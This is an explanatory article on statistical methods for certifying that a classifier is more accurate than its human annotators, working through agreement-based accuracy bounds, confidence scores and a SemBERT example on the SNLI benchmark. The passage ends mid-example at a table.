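# Certifying Classifiers That Outperform Humans

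## Why human labels misgrade a classifier that is more accurate than people

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people, called annotators, have already labelled. They then grade it on new examples by counting how often its answers match the annotators' labels. Some annotators are crowdworkers and some are specialists such as radiologists, and any of them may be wrong. When several annotators have labelled the same item, developers commonly treat the label that most of them chose, the majority label, as correct.

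This way of grading becomes unreliable when the classifier may be more accurate than its annotators. The true label of an item is its correct category, whether or not anyone can observe it, and the true accuracy of a person or program is the share of items on which they give the true label. Some papers call these the "oracle label" and "oracle accuracy". The agreement rate between two labellers is the share of items on which both give the same label. We can compute an agreement rate from the labels alone, but computing true accuracy requires the true labels, which may be unavailable. Developers often report a classifier's agreement rate with the majority labels as its "accuracy", but "measured score" is a safer name.

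In games such as chess, a program can show that it is better than the world champion by winning, because the rules determine the result without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu contrast this with classification, where human annotations often serve as the ground truth. That practice assumes that the humans are better than any model trained on their labels.

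### How better classifiers get worse scores

Suppose 100 items fall into two categories and the labels are correct for 80 of them. Three classifiers all give the right answer on those 80 and differ only on the 20 mislabelled items.

| True accuracy | Right on the 80 correctly labelled items | Right on the 20 mislabelled items | Same wrong answer as the label | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
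| 90% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 95% | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

When there are only two categories, a classifier that gets a mislabelled item wrong must give the same answer as the annotators, so it is marked correct. If it is improved and gets that item right, it is marked wrong. The perfect classifier therefore comes last, with a measured score equal to the accuracy of the labels. A program that reproduced all 20 human errors would score 100%.

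*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general result about classifiers that sort items into two categories. If every classifier in a set is right on every item where the labels are right, their measured scores rank them in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy. The paper is mainly about labels from a language model acting as judge (a judge is a person or model that marks another system's answers as right or wrong), but the proof holds for labels from any source, including crowdworkers.

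The condition is strong, because even a very good classifier mislabels some items that people label correctly. Dorner and colleagues motivate the condition with Mania and Sra's earlier observation that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. But that observation is only about classifiers, and human annotators may well make mistakes on different items than classifiers do.

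Some algebra shows what happens without the condition. Let *c* be the share of labels that are correct, *p* the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and *r* its accuracy on mislabelled ones. With two categories:

true accuracy = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*r*

measured score = *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

Improvement on correctly labelled items raises true accuracy and the measured score equally, but improvement on mislabelled items raises true accuracy and lowers the measured score by the same amount. Suppose 80% of labels are correct. If a classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled items, *p*, rises from 70% to 90% while its accuracy on mislabelled items, *r*, stays at 50%, its true accuracy and measured score both rise from 66% to 82%. If *r* then rises from 50% to 90%, true accuracy reaches 90% but the measured score drops to 74%. Human labels can therefore rank weak classifiers correctly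 for years, then begin to misrank classifiers once most of the remaining improvement is on items the annotators mislabelled.

The result is weaker when there are more than two categories. A classifier and an annotator can then give different wrong answers, so correcting one of the classifier's errors lowers its score only if its old answer matched the wrong label. A perfect classifier's score still equals the accuracy of the labels.

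Dorner and colleagues illustrated the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, to grade a Claude Sonnet model and a series of fictitious better versions of it. They created these versions by changing some of the model's wrong answers to right ones. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. The ranking of the ten strongest real models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 was also badly out of order when Llama 3 70B, at 79% accuracy, supplied the labels, though in this case the order did not fully reverse. Both tests used machine labels in place of human ones, so they confirm the mechanism but do not show how much human labels distort results in practice.

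Even very accurate labels can rank classifiers incorrectly. With two categories and a fraction *c* of the labels correct, a measured score can differ from the true accuracy by as much as 1 − *c* in either direction. Without further assumptions, a ranking of two classifiers is therefore reliable only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − *c*). If 95% of the labels are correct, that is a difference of more than ten percentage points. Leading models commonly differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues say that ranking them requires labels that are more than 99% correct. A small set of true labels can correct the bias, but adding labels from a judge weaker than the classifier reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half.

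### How an imitator overtakes its teachers

A classifier trained only on human labels can become more accurate than the people who provided them, because training averages out the errors that people make at random. The classifier still learns the errors that people make consistently.

Suppose 90 out of 100 film reviews are plainly worded, and each annotator labels such a review correctly 80% of the time, with random errors. The other ten are sarcastic, and 60% of annotators mistake the sarcasm for praise. The average annotator then has a true accuracy of 76%. A classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of review gets all the plain ones right and all the sarcastic ones wrong, for a true accuracy of 90%. It agrees with the average annotator on 78% of reviews, but with the majority labels of a large panel on 100%, because the majority also mislabels the ten sarcastic reviews.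 Mistakes that two labellers make on the same items more often than chance would produce are called shared errors, and they raise the agreement rate just as correct labels do.

Psychologists knew long before machine learning that simple rules could beat experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that the clinician and the formula chose from a short list of outcomes, used the same data, and were scored by their average performance over many cases. Under these conditions, the formulas were seldom worse and often much better. Recht also reports a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 predictions. Mechanical methods led by roughly five percentage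 points or more in 46% of them, and clinicians led substantially in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that the scoring method largely determines the result in advance. Among people whose recorded data are identical, forecasting the more likely outcome for everyone gives the best average score. If 70% of such a group reoffend, forecasting "yes" for all is right 70% of the time, while an expert who says "yes" to a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time. To do better, the expert has to notice something missing from the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week.

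Meehl's formulas, however, had learned from recorded outcomes, which are better training data than clinicians' judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested formulas that learned only from clinicians' judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less psychotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted those ratings from the same scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he checked both against the diagnoses, the formula was more accurate for 86% of the psychologists. When he built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate 72% of the time. Goldberg attributed this to the formulas' consistency, because people get bored, tired and distracted,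 and give different answers to the same profile on different days.

The gain was small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula imitating a psychologist reached 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average gave 0.33, so imitation added nothing once averaging had removed most of the noise. The best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses directly reached 0.46. We would expect shared errors to account for part of the remaining gap. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the worth of some information, a model of those judges will also weight it wrongly.

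In all five studies tabulated in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), models of the judges beat the judges. But formulas with random weights, which had only the direction of each variable right, did about as well on average, and formulas with equal weights did better. So a consistent rule that uses the right variables may beat experts even if it captures nothing special in their judgment.

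*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses a formal model to derive five sources of an imitator's advantage, one of which is noise. Another is specialisation. If each radiologist labels the kind of scan they know best, a model trained on all the labels may outdo any one of them. A third is interpolation. If one person's observations reveal the effect of one factor and a second person's reveal the effect of another, a model trained on both can answer a question that depends on both factors, which neither person could. The model may also start from prior assumptions that fit the world better than people's do. Finally, it may pick up tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but cannot put into words.

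In Cunningham's model, if people also record guesses about matters outside their expertise, the imitator blends in those guesses and does worse than each person in that person's area of expertise. He found little firm evidence of machines surpassing people in these ways, and pointed out that benchmarks that treat human labels as ground truth would not show it if they had. One remedy he suggested for image recognition is to build the test so that the truth is known beforehand, for example by photographing actual dogs instead of collecting pictures that people think show dogs.

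### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

*Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) found six papers reporting a total of 20 systems that scored above their annotators' agreement. Many researchers have held that if two annotators agree on only 70% of items, nobody should expect a machine to do better than 70%. Boguslav and Cohen used a professional literature search service to look for the origin of this belief. They quote six papers that state it outright, some by leading figures in language processing, but none of the papers they found cites a source for it.

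Those 20 systems are enough to refute a strict ceiling, but they were found by searching for exceptions, so they don't show how common exceptions are. Researchers in the field also usually compare a system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with an agreement measure such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The two are comparable only when chance agreement is close to zero.

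In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) removed the mismatch by simulating the whole process and measuring the model's agreement with annotators in the same way as the annotators' agreement with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items as positive or negative, each with a probability that depended on a single variable. A standard statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58 by F1 and 0.16 by kappa, while the model's agreement with them averaged 0.67 by F1 and 0.35 by kappa.

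A model can agree with each of two annotators more often than they agree with each other. If each annotator independently labels an item positive with probability 0.8, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always gives the more likely answer agrees with each annotator with probability 0.8. The model's agreement rate is higher for any probability strictly between one half and one.

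Richie and colleagues then varied the set-up to include annotators with different thresholds, more consistent annotators, models that lacked one of the variables people used, and models whose answers were partly random. The model's score exceeded the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Differences between annotators increased its lead, because its answers were a compromise, closer to each annotator's than the annotators' were to each other. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked a variable. The belief that human agreement is a ceiling on model scores may have survived because, for decades, most models lacked much of the information people used and did fall short of human agreement. Agreement and model scores also tend to rise and fall together, which can easily be mistaken for evidence of a ceiling.

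The simulations contain no true labels, so they concern only the measured score. True accuracy can exceed the agreement rate by even more than the measured score can. In a two-category task, two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of items, yet a classifier could be right on every item. Under certain assumptions, agreement rates do limit true accuracy, but the limits are not the agreement rate itself.

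### Better than which humans?

Saying that a classifier is "better than humans" means little without specifying which humans. Cunningham distinguishes four versions of the claim. The machine's error may be smaller than the average error of individual people, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best single person, or the error of whichever person does best on each question. Beating the average person is easier than beating the averaged answer, because averaging cancels noise. The best single person may be harder or easier to beat than the averaged answer, depending on the task.

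Goldberg's figures show how much the choice matters. The typical formula (0.31) beat the typical psychologist (0.28) but lost to the panel of 29 (0.35) and the best psychologist (0.39). The best formula (0.43) beat them all, but Goldberg needed the diagnoses to identify it. The best psychologist also changed from one hospital sample to the next, and Goldberg saw no dependable way to pick out the best judge without diagnoses. Anyone who claims to beat "the best expert" therefore needs to explain how that expert was identified.

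The human standard also depends on how much time and information people have. Meehl's comparison gave the clinician and the formula the same data, so a win for the formula doesn't show that it would beat a clinician who can examine the patient or order another test. Cunningham notes that in content moderation the accepted truth is typically either a majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. A classifier might well beat a hurried rater without matching the senior employee. In some tasks, human judgment defines the truth. If a sentence means what ordinary readers take it to mean, a machine can be more consistent than any one reader but not more correct than readers in general. A useful certificate therefore states that a classifier's true accuracy exceeds a named human standard, and gives the confidence and assumptions behind that claim.

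Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that for some tasks people may be unable to tell when a machine has surpassed them. He imagines someone in 1970 deciding to evaluate chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The grades would have tracked playing strength for decades. They would have started to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win, and ten years later they would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play one another. He grants that some other tasks can also be tested, since people can check a mathematical proof and count a self-driving car's accidents. He worries about tasks that have no such test, where the grades depend on the judgment of the people being surpassed.

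Manheim's medical example is a model that detects a cancer on a scan in which no radiologist can see one. Every study has a reference standard, a procedure whose result is treated as the true label, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. If the standard is a panel reading the same scan, the correct detection counts as a false alarm and the model scores worse than the doctors. A visible tumour a year later would settle the question, but Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because a doctor who rejects a recommended drug as an obvious mistake never finds out what it would have done for that patient.

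## Bounding human and machine accuracy from agreement alone

Xu and colleagues proved that agreement rates, which can be computed without true labels, bound true accuracy. Agreement among the annotators gives an upper bound on the accuracy of the average annotator, meaning one picked at random from the pool. Agreement between the classifier and the majority labels gives a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier's lower bound is higher than the average annotator's upper bound, the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator.

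Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, described earlier ways to infer the accuracy of yes-or-no ratings from how often raters agree. These methods give either a direct estimate of accuracy or an upper bound on it, depending on how the raters arrive at their ratings. Xu and colleagues pair this kind of upper bound with a lower bound on a machine's accuracy.

### A ceiling on the average annotator

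Take two annotators with true accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. When both are right about an item they give the same label, because each item has only one true label. They may also agree by making the same mistake. So:

agreement rate ≥ share of items on which both are right

The next step assumes positive dependence: an annotator is at least as likely to be right on the items another annotator gets right as on items in general. Xu and colleagues expect this to hold because some items are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone, and because annotators often have similar backgrounds. If the two annotators' errors were independent, both would be right on a share *a*₁*a*₂ of the items. Positive dependence can only raise that share, so:

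agreement rate ≥ *a*₁*a*₂

If the two are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate. For a larger panel, the proof averages over every ordered pair of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves. Over all those pairs, the products of accuracies average to exactly the square of the panel's mean accuracy. With two annotators, for example, (*a*₁² + 2*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂²)/4 is the square of (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2. The agreement rate is at least as large as the product for every pair, and for a self-pair it is 1. Therefore:

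mean true accuracy ≤ √(average agreement rate over all pairs)

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time in a two-category task, with independent errors, agree on 68% of items. The square root of 0.68 is 82.5%, which is 2.5 points above their real accuracy because the 68% includes the 4% of items that both get wrong. With more categories, two wrong answers match less often. If they never matched, the pair would agree on 64% of items and the square root would be exactly 80%.

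Shared errors among annotators therefore raise the ceiling on human accuracy. Two annotators who copied each other would agree on everything, so their ceiling would be 100%, which is valid but uninformative. Raising the human ceiling can hide a classifier's advantage, but it cannot create a false one.

### Whether to count self-agreement

The self-pairs make the ceiling looser, because they count as perfect agreement whatever the annotator's accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore define two versions. The strict ceiling, which they call "theoretical", includes the self-pairs. The empirical ceiling leaves them out and averages only over pairs of different people. For a panel of *K* annotators:

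strict² = 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) × empirical²

The difference shrinks as the panel grows, but most datasets have few labels per item. Xu and colleagues computed both ceilings for two collections of English text. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) consists of sentence pairs, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of sentences from film reviews, which they sorted into either two or five grades of sentiment. The agreement rates below are the squares of the empirical ceilings.

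| Test set | Categories | Labels per item | Agreement between different annotators | Empirical ceiling | Strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 5 | 77% | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| SST, two grades | 2 | 3 | 88% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| SST, five grades | 5 | 3 | 44% | 66.0% | 79.0% |

Xu and colleagues used the empirical ceiling for their certificates because it is generally tighter than the strict ceiling, but it can be too low when annotators differ in accuracy. Suppose one annotator is always right and the other is right 80% of the time. They agree on 80% of items, so the empirical ceiling is √0.80, or 89.4%, but their mean accuracy is 90%. Positive dependence holds here, but the ceiling still fails because the product of two unequal numbers (here 0.80) is smaller than the square of their mean (0.81). The strict ceiling is 94.9%, which is above the mean accuracy.

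This failure is usually small. Under positive dependence, the square of the empirical ceiling is at most the variance of the annotators' accuracies divided by *K* − 1 below the square of their mean accuracy. For five annotators with a mean accuracy of 88% and a standard deviation of ten points, the ceiling would be at most about 0.14 points too low. Annotators' shared mistakes would often raise it by more than that.

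The error can be larger when positive dependence fails. For example, if one specialist is right on items 1 to 70 of 100 and another is right on items 31 to 100, each has an accuracy of 70%. With two categories, they agree only on items 31 to 70, so the empirical ceiling is √0.40, or 63%, which is below their true accuracy. The strict ceiling is 84%.

Xu and colleagues also assume positive dependence in their proof of the strict ceiling, but the strict ceiling holds without it. For each item, take the share of the panel that is right. The square of the average share is at most the average of the squared shares, because a variance cannot be negative. The average of the squared shares is the probability that two random draws from the panel, with the same person allowed twice, are both right about a random item. Two draws that are both right must agree, so this probability is at most the probability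 that they agree, which is the square of the strict ceiling. The average share therefore cannot exceed the strict ceiling, and the only assumption needed is that each item has one true label.

### A floor under the classifier

The floor follows from the algebra used earlier for measured scores, where *c* was the share of correct labels and *p* and *r* were the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled items. The labels are now the majority's, and *q* is the share of mislabelled items on which the classifier repeats the majority's wrong answer. Then:

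true accuracy = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*r*

agreement with the majority = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*

The first terms are the same, so agreement with the majority is a lower bound on true accuracy whenever *q* is no larger than *r*. This means that where the majority is wrong, the classifier gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that the classifier gives the true label at least as often as any single wrong label, but their proof uses this only for the wrong label that the majority chose.

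With two categories, each item has only one wrong answer, so a classifier's measured score is a lower bound on its true accuracy only if the classifier is right on at least half of the items the majority mislabelled. All three classifiers in the earlier table met this condition, so none had a measured score above its true accuracy. A fourth classifier that was right on all 80 correctly labelled items but only five of the 20 mislabelled ones would have a true accuracy of 85% and a measured score of 95%.

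With more than two categories, the classifier can be wrong on most of the majority's mistakes and still meet the condition. In a three-category task, it might give the true label on 40% of those mistakes, the majority's wrong label on 35%, and the remaining wrong label on 25%.

The floor is the measured score that developers publish as "accuracy", so Xu and colleagues could take the floors for well-known language classifiers from earlier papers without running the classifiers again. They compare classifiers with the majority label rather than a single annotator's label because a more accurate reference brings the floor closer to the true accuracy. The gap between the two is (1 − *c*)(*r* − *q*), which cannot exceed the share of majority labels that are wrong.

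Xu and colleagues call their assumption mild because even a random guesser, which picks the true label as often as any other, satisfies it. But a classifier trained on human labels may have learned the majority's mistakes, like the film-review imitator that read sarcasm as praise. The floor on the classifier's accuracy can then be false. Errors that annotators share with one another only loosen the ceiling on human accuracy.

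### A confidence score for a finite test set

The agreement rates so far have been exact, but a test set gives only estimates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be off. If *N* independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*Nt*²), where exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The same limit applies to the probability that the average falls short by *t* or more. For an error of at least two percentage points in one direction, the limit is 0.45 with 1,000 items and 0.0003 with 10,000.

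Xu and colleagues apply the inequality to two averages over items. The first is the measured floor *L*, for which each item counts as 1 if the classifier matches the majority label and 0 if not. The second is *U*², the square of the measured ceiling *U*, for which each item's value is the share of annotator pairs who agree on it. Allowances for sampling error, *t*ₗ and *t*ᵤ, lower the floor to *L* − *t*ₗ and raise the ceiling to √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ). The second allowance goes under the root because the inequality applies to the agreement rate *U*², not its square root.

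The allowances are as large as they can be when the lowered floor just meets the raised ceiling:

*L* − *t*ₗ = √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ)

If the assumptions hold, the classifier can then be worse than the average annotator only if at least one of the two estimates is off by more than its allowance. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities, which gives the confidence score:

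*S* = 1 − exp(−2*N t*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*N t*ₗ²)

Many pairs of allowances satisfy the equation, and there are two methods for choosing one. The simpler method sets *t*ᵤ to half the difference between *L* and *U* and solves for *t*ₗ. The other searches numerically for the pair with the highest *S*. To certify a lead of at least one point, for example, a researcher can require the lowered floor to exceed the raised ceiling by one point.

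Hoeffding's inequality applies to allowances fixed in advance, but both recipes choose them after looking at the data. Doubling the sum of the two probabilities is enough to correct for this, and it makes little difference when *S* is close to one. More importantly, *S* accounts only for random variation in which test items are selected, not for the chance that the assumptions are false.

### A worked certificate: SemBERT on SNLI

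SNLI tests whether a program can tell how two sentences are related. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers captions of photographs and asked them to write new sentences that were definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction) of the same scene. "A soccer game with multiple males playing", for example, entails "Some men are playing a sport". Four more workers, eventually from a group of about 30 trusted ones, then labelled each pair in the test set. Each pair therefore had five labels, including the one its writer intended, and any label with at least three votes was the majority label.

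SemBERT is a language model that adds information about who did what to whom in a sentence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding*, reported that its best version matched 91.9% of the majority labels in the SNLI test set, a record at the time. With a floor of 0.919, an empirical ceiling of 0.879 and 10,000 test items, the simpler recipe runs as follows:

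- The first allowance is *t*ᵤ = (0.919 − 0.879)/2 = 0.020.
- The raised ceiling is √(0.879² + 0.020) = 0.8903.
- The second allowance is *t*ₗ = 0.919 − 0.8903 = 0.0287.
- The first probability is exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.020²) = exp(−8), or about 0.0003.
- The second probability is exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.0287²), or less than one in ten million.
- The confidence score is *S* = 0.9997.

The numerical search raised the score to 0.9999. Xu and colleagues concluded that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator with high probability.

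The exact number of items hardly affects the score. About 2% of validated pairs had no majority label, and Bowman and colleagues left these out of their evaluations. With 9,800 items instead of 10,000, the score is 0.9996. Keeping those pairs and counting SemBERT as wrong on all of them would lower the floor to about 0.901 and the score to about 0.90.

The choice of ceiling matters more. Xu and colleagues proved their confidence score theorem for the strict ceiling but calculated the scores with the empirical one. With the strict ceiling of 0.904, the same method gives SemBERT a score of only 0.58, and the best choice of allowances gives about 0.71. Most statisticians would not accept either score as a certificate.

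The empirical ceiling is probably sound here because the five "annotators" on SNLI are positions in a list, which different workers filled for different pairs. Mixing workers this way evens out accuracy across positions, except perhaps in the one that holds the writer's own label.

A simpler ceiling also supports the certificate. On any item, the share of annotators who are right cannot exceed the share who gave the most popular label. So even without positive dependence, the average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed the average rate of agreement with the most popular label. Across all the pairs that Bowman and colleagues validated, individual labels matched the majority label 89.0% of the time. If the figure for the test set is about the same, SemBERT's floor is nearly three points above this ceiling, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a score of about 0.97. Measuring agreement with the majority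 label favors the annotators, because their own labels helped determine it, and can understate the accuracy of a classifier whose labels were not counted.

Later classifiers have made the choice of ceiling less important. HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Snli*, a table of published results, lists the model UnitedSynT5 with a measured score of 94.7%. Even with the strict ceiling, that gives a confidence score of 0.9999.

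The certificate therefore depends mainly on the floor. SemBERT's four-point margin over the empirical ceiling would disappear if, for example, the majority labels were wrong on 8% of items and SemBERT repeated three quarters of those mistakes while correcting the rest. The human standard is also modest, since it is the average label from a pool of crowdworkers rather than a linguist's careful reading or even the majority label of the same crowdworkers.

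### Low scores are not evidence of inferiority

If the assumptions hold, the confidence that the classifier beats the average annotator is at least *S* and may be much higher. A low score means that the method cannot issue a certificate, but it does not show that the classifier is worse than people.

*S* can be negative, because the two probabilities can add up to more than one. The language model BERT-large matched 94.9% of the labels in the two-grade version of SST, one percentage point above the empirical ceiling of 93.9%. That test set has only 1,821 items, and the simpler recipe gives a score of about −0.73. Probabilities are never negative, so a guarantee of "at least −0.73" carries no information. StructBERT, a later model, matched 97.1% of the labels and scored 0.47, or 0.62 with the numerical search. With the same agreement rates on a test set of 10,000 items, it would have scored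 about 0.99.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. It allows for the most variation that values between 0 and 1 can have, as happens when a classifier matches the labels half the time. A rate near 95% varies much less from sample to sample. For BERT-large's floor, the standard error is about half a percentage point, but the inequality allows for more than twice that. A method that used the actual variation could certify some classifiers that this one cannot.

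Sometimes the floor is below the ceiling and no amount of data would help. In the five-grade version of SST, the best classifier that Xu and colleagues considered had a floor of 59.1%, against an empirical ceiling of 66.0%. It may still have been more accurate than the average annotator. A perfect classifier's floor equals the accuracy of the labels it is compared with, so if those labels are poor enough, even a perfect classifier can't be certified. Adding annotators helps with both bounds, because a larger panel's majority is usually more accurate and its strict ceiling is tighter. Xu and colleagues recommend having more annotators than categories, but the five-grade version of SST had three annotators for five categories.

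### Items without a single true label

Both limits assume that every item has exactly one true label. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences for which this is doubtful. One reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but not if they describe different ones. SNLI reduces this problem by tying both sentences to one photographed scene, but Bowman and colleagues still thought that the remaining disagreement partly reflected real uncertainty about what can be inferred from a sentence.

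When items are ambiguous, a classifier can be certified as better than humans even if no annotator has made a mistake. Suppose every item in a two-category task has two defensible readings, and each annotator independently prefers the first with probability 0.6. Two annotators agree 52% of the time, so the empirical ceiling on their accuracy is 72%. A classifier that always picks the first reading will match the majority labels of a large panel almost every time. The calculation would certify it as more accurate than people, although it only chooses the popular reading more consistently.

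*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives evidence that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement in practice. The three researchers took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. They, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models labelled the texts using the same written instructions. All but an older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

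People and models could also disagree on the same texts because those texts are hard to classify, even if each has one right answer. The effect of clearer instructions is better evidence of ambiguity, because the texts did not change. It also suggests that anyone using the agreement limits should clarify the instructions before measuring agreement. Otherwise, a low human ceiling may reflect vague instructions rather than human error.

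Nakamura and colleagues avoid true labels by testing whether models and people behave alike. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes a similar approach to decide whether a model can replace an annotator. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and scores both that person and the model on how well their labels match those of the remaining annotators. It then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person. Leaving the person out ensures that they aren't scored against their own labels. But the remaining annotators still set the standard, so when they all make the same mistake, a model that gives the true label scores lower than a person who makes that mistake too.

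## Testing the agreement bounds, and how they can certify the wrong classifier

The assumptions behind the agreement bounds concern true labels, so nobody can check them on a benchmark that has only human labels. Xu and colleagues therefore built two tasks in which counting gives the true label. Each image showed 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and annotators named either the most common of three colours or the most common of five shapes. One image had 15 blue, 14 red and 11 yellow objects, so its true label was "blue".

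A program generated 100 images for each task and recorded the counts. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, labelled each image. The average annotator was right on 83.6% of the colour images but only 54.2% of the shape images. The classifiers were object detectors, which locate the objects in an image so that each kind can be counted. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained a strong detector on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128.

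### Results with known answers

Positive dependence held narrowly in both tasks. An annotator was right on 85.0% of the colour images that another annotator got right, compared with 83.6% of all colour images. For shapes, the figures were 58.6% and 54.2%.

Both ceilings were above the annotators' real accuracy, as they should be. The paper's kappa figures, which discount chance agreement, help estimate the gap. With three categories, chance agreement is at least one third, so a kappa of 0.60 for colour implies an agreement rate of at least 74% and an empirical ceiling of at least 86%. For shape, where kappa was only 0.24, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of at least 62%. The ceilings therefore exceeded the annotators' real accuracy by at least two points for colour and at least eight for shape.

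The floor requires that, when the majority is wrong, the classifier gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. On the colour images that the majority mislabelled, both detectors were right every time. On the mislabelled shape images, the strong detector was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%, so both met this condition too. But these percentages match 17 and 11 out of 19, which suggests that the shape result rests on only 19 images. With so few images, the weak detector's 11 right answers and 8 wrong ones could easily be luck.

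The strong detector's floor rose above both ceilings once there were more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape. For the weak colour detector, the floor and the empirical ceiling were still very close with more than seven annotators.

Xu and colleagues reported confidence scores only for their language tasks. Their 100 colour images would have been too few for a high score, since even a detector that matched the majority on all of them would have scored at most about 0.64.

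The experiment also tested the floor's assumption where it is most likely to hold. Unlike most classifiers, the detectors learned from computer-generated images with computer-generated labels, so their training data contained no human mistakes for them to copy.

### Results without known answers

Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to published results on SST and SNLI. In the table below, the first number in each range comes from the simpler method for choosing allowances and the second from a search for the best ones. "None" means the floor is below the ceiling, so no score is possible. The scores in the last column have been recalculated.

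| Test set | Classifier | Floor | Score with empirical ceiling | Score with strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five grades | RoBERTa with a self-explaining layer | 59.1% | none | none |
| SST, two grades | BERT-large | 94.9% | below 0 | none |
| SST, two grades | StructBERT | 97.1% | 0.47 to 0.62 | below 0 |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 85.5% | none | none |
| SNLI | OpenAI's original GPT | 89.9% | 0.85 to 0.93 | none |
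| SNLI | SemBERT | 91.9% | 0.9997 to 0.9999 | 0.58 to 0.71 |

These models are years out of date, but the table is still a useful record of how the certificate behaves. Only SemBERT's score with the empirical ceiling is convincing, and it doesn't survive the strict ceiling. With SemBERT's floor of 0.919, the strict ceiling of 0.904 and 10,000 test items, the calculation is:

| Step | Simpler recipe | Best allowances |
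|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the ceiling, *t*ᵤ | 0.0075 | 0.0110 |
| Raised ceiling, √(0.904² + *t*ᵤ) | 0.9081 | 0.9101 |
| Allowance for the floor, *t*ₗ = 0.919 − raised ceiling | 0.0109 | 0.0089 |
| exp(−20,000 *t*ᵤ²) | 0.325 | 0.089 |
| exp(−20,000 *t*ₗ²) | 0.094 | 0.203 |
| Confidence score, *S* | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Using the strict ceiling cuts SemBERT's margin from 4.0 points to 1.5. Because the allowances are squared in the exponent, a modest loss of margin causes a large loss of confidence. If a larger test set of 20,000 items had the same agreement rates, the best allowances would give a score of about 0.95 even under the strict ceiling.

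More data can't help if the floor itself is wrong, though.

### A false certificate

Suppose a test has two categories, 100 items and a very large panel of annotators. Twenty of the items are misleading, and each annotator gets them wrong 90% of the time. On the other 80 items, each annotator is wrong 5% of the time. On any given item, the annotators err independently. A classifier repeats the majority's mistake on all 20 misleading items and makes five mistakes on the rest.

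| | 20 misleading items | 80 other items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator is right | 10% | 95% | 78% |
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Majority label is right | 0% | 100% | 80% |
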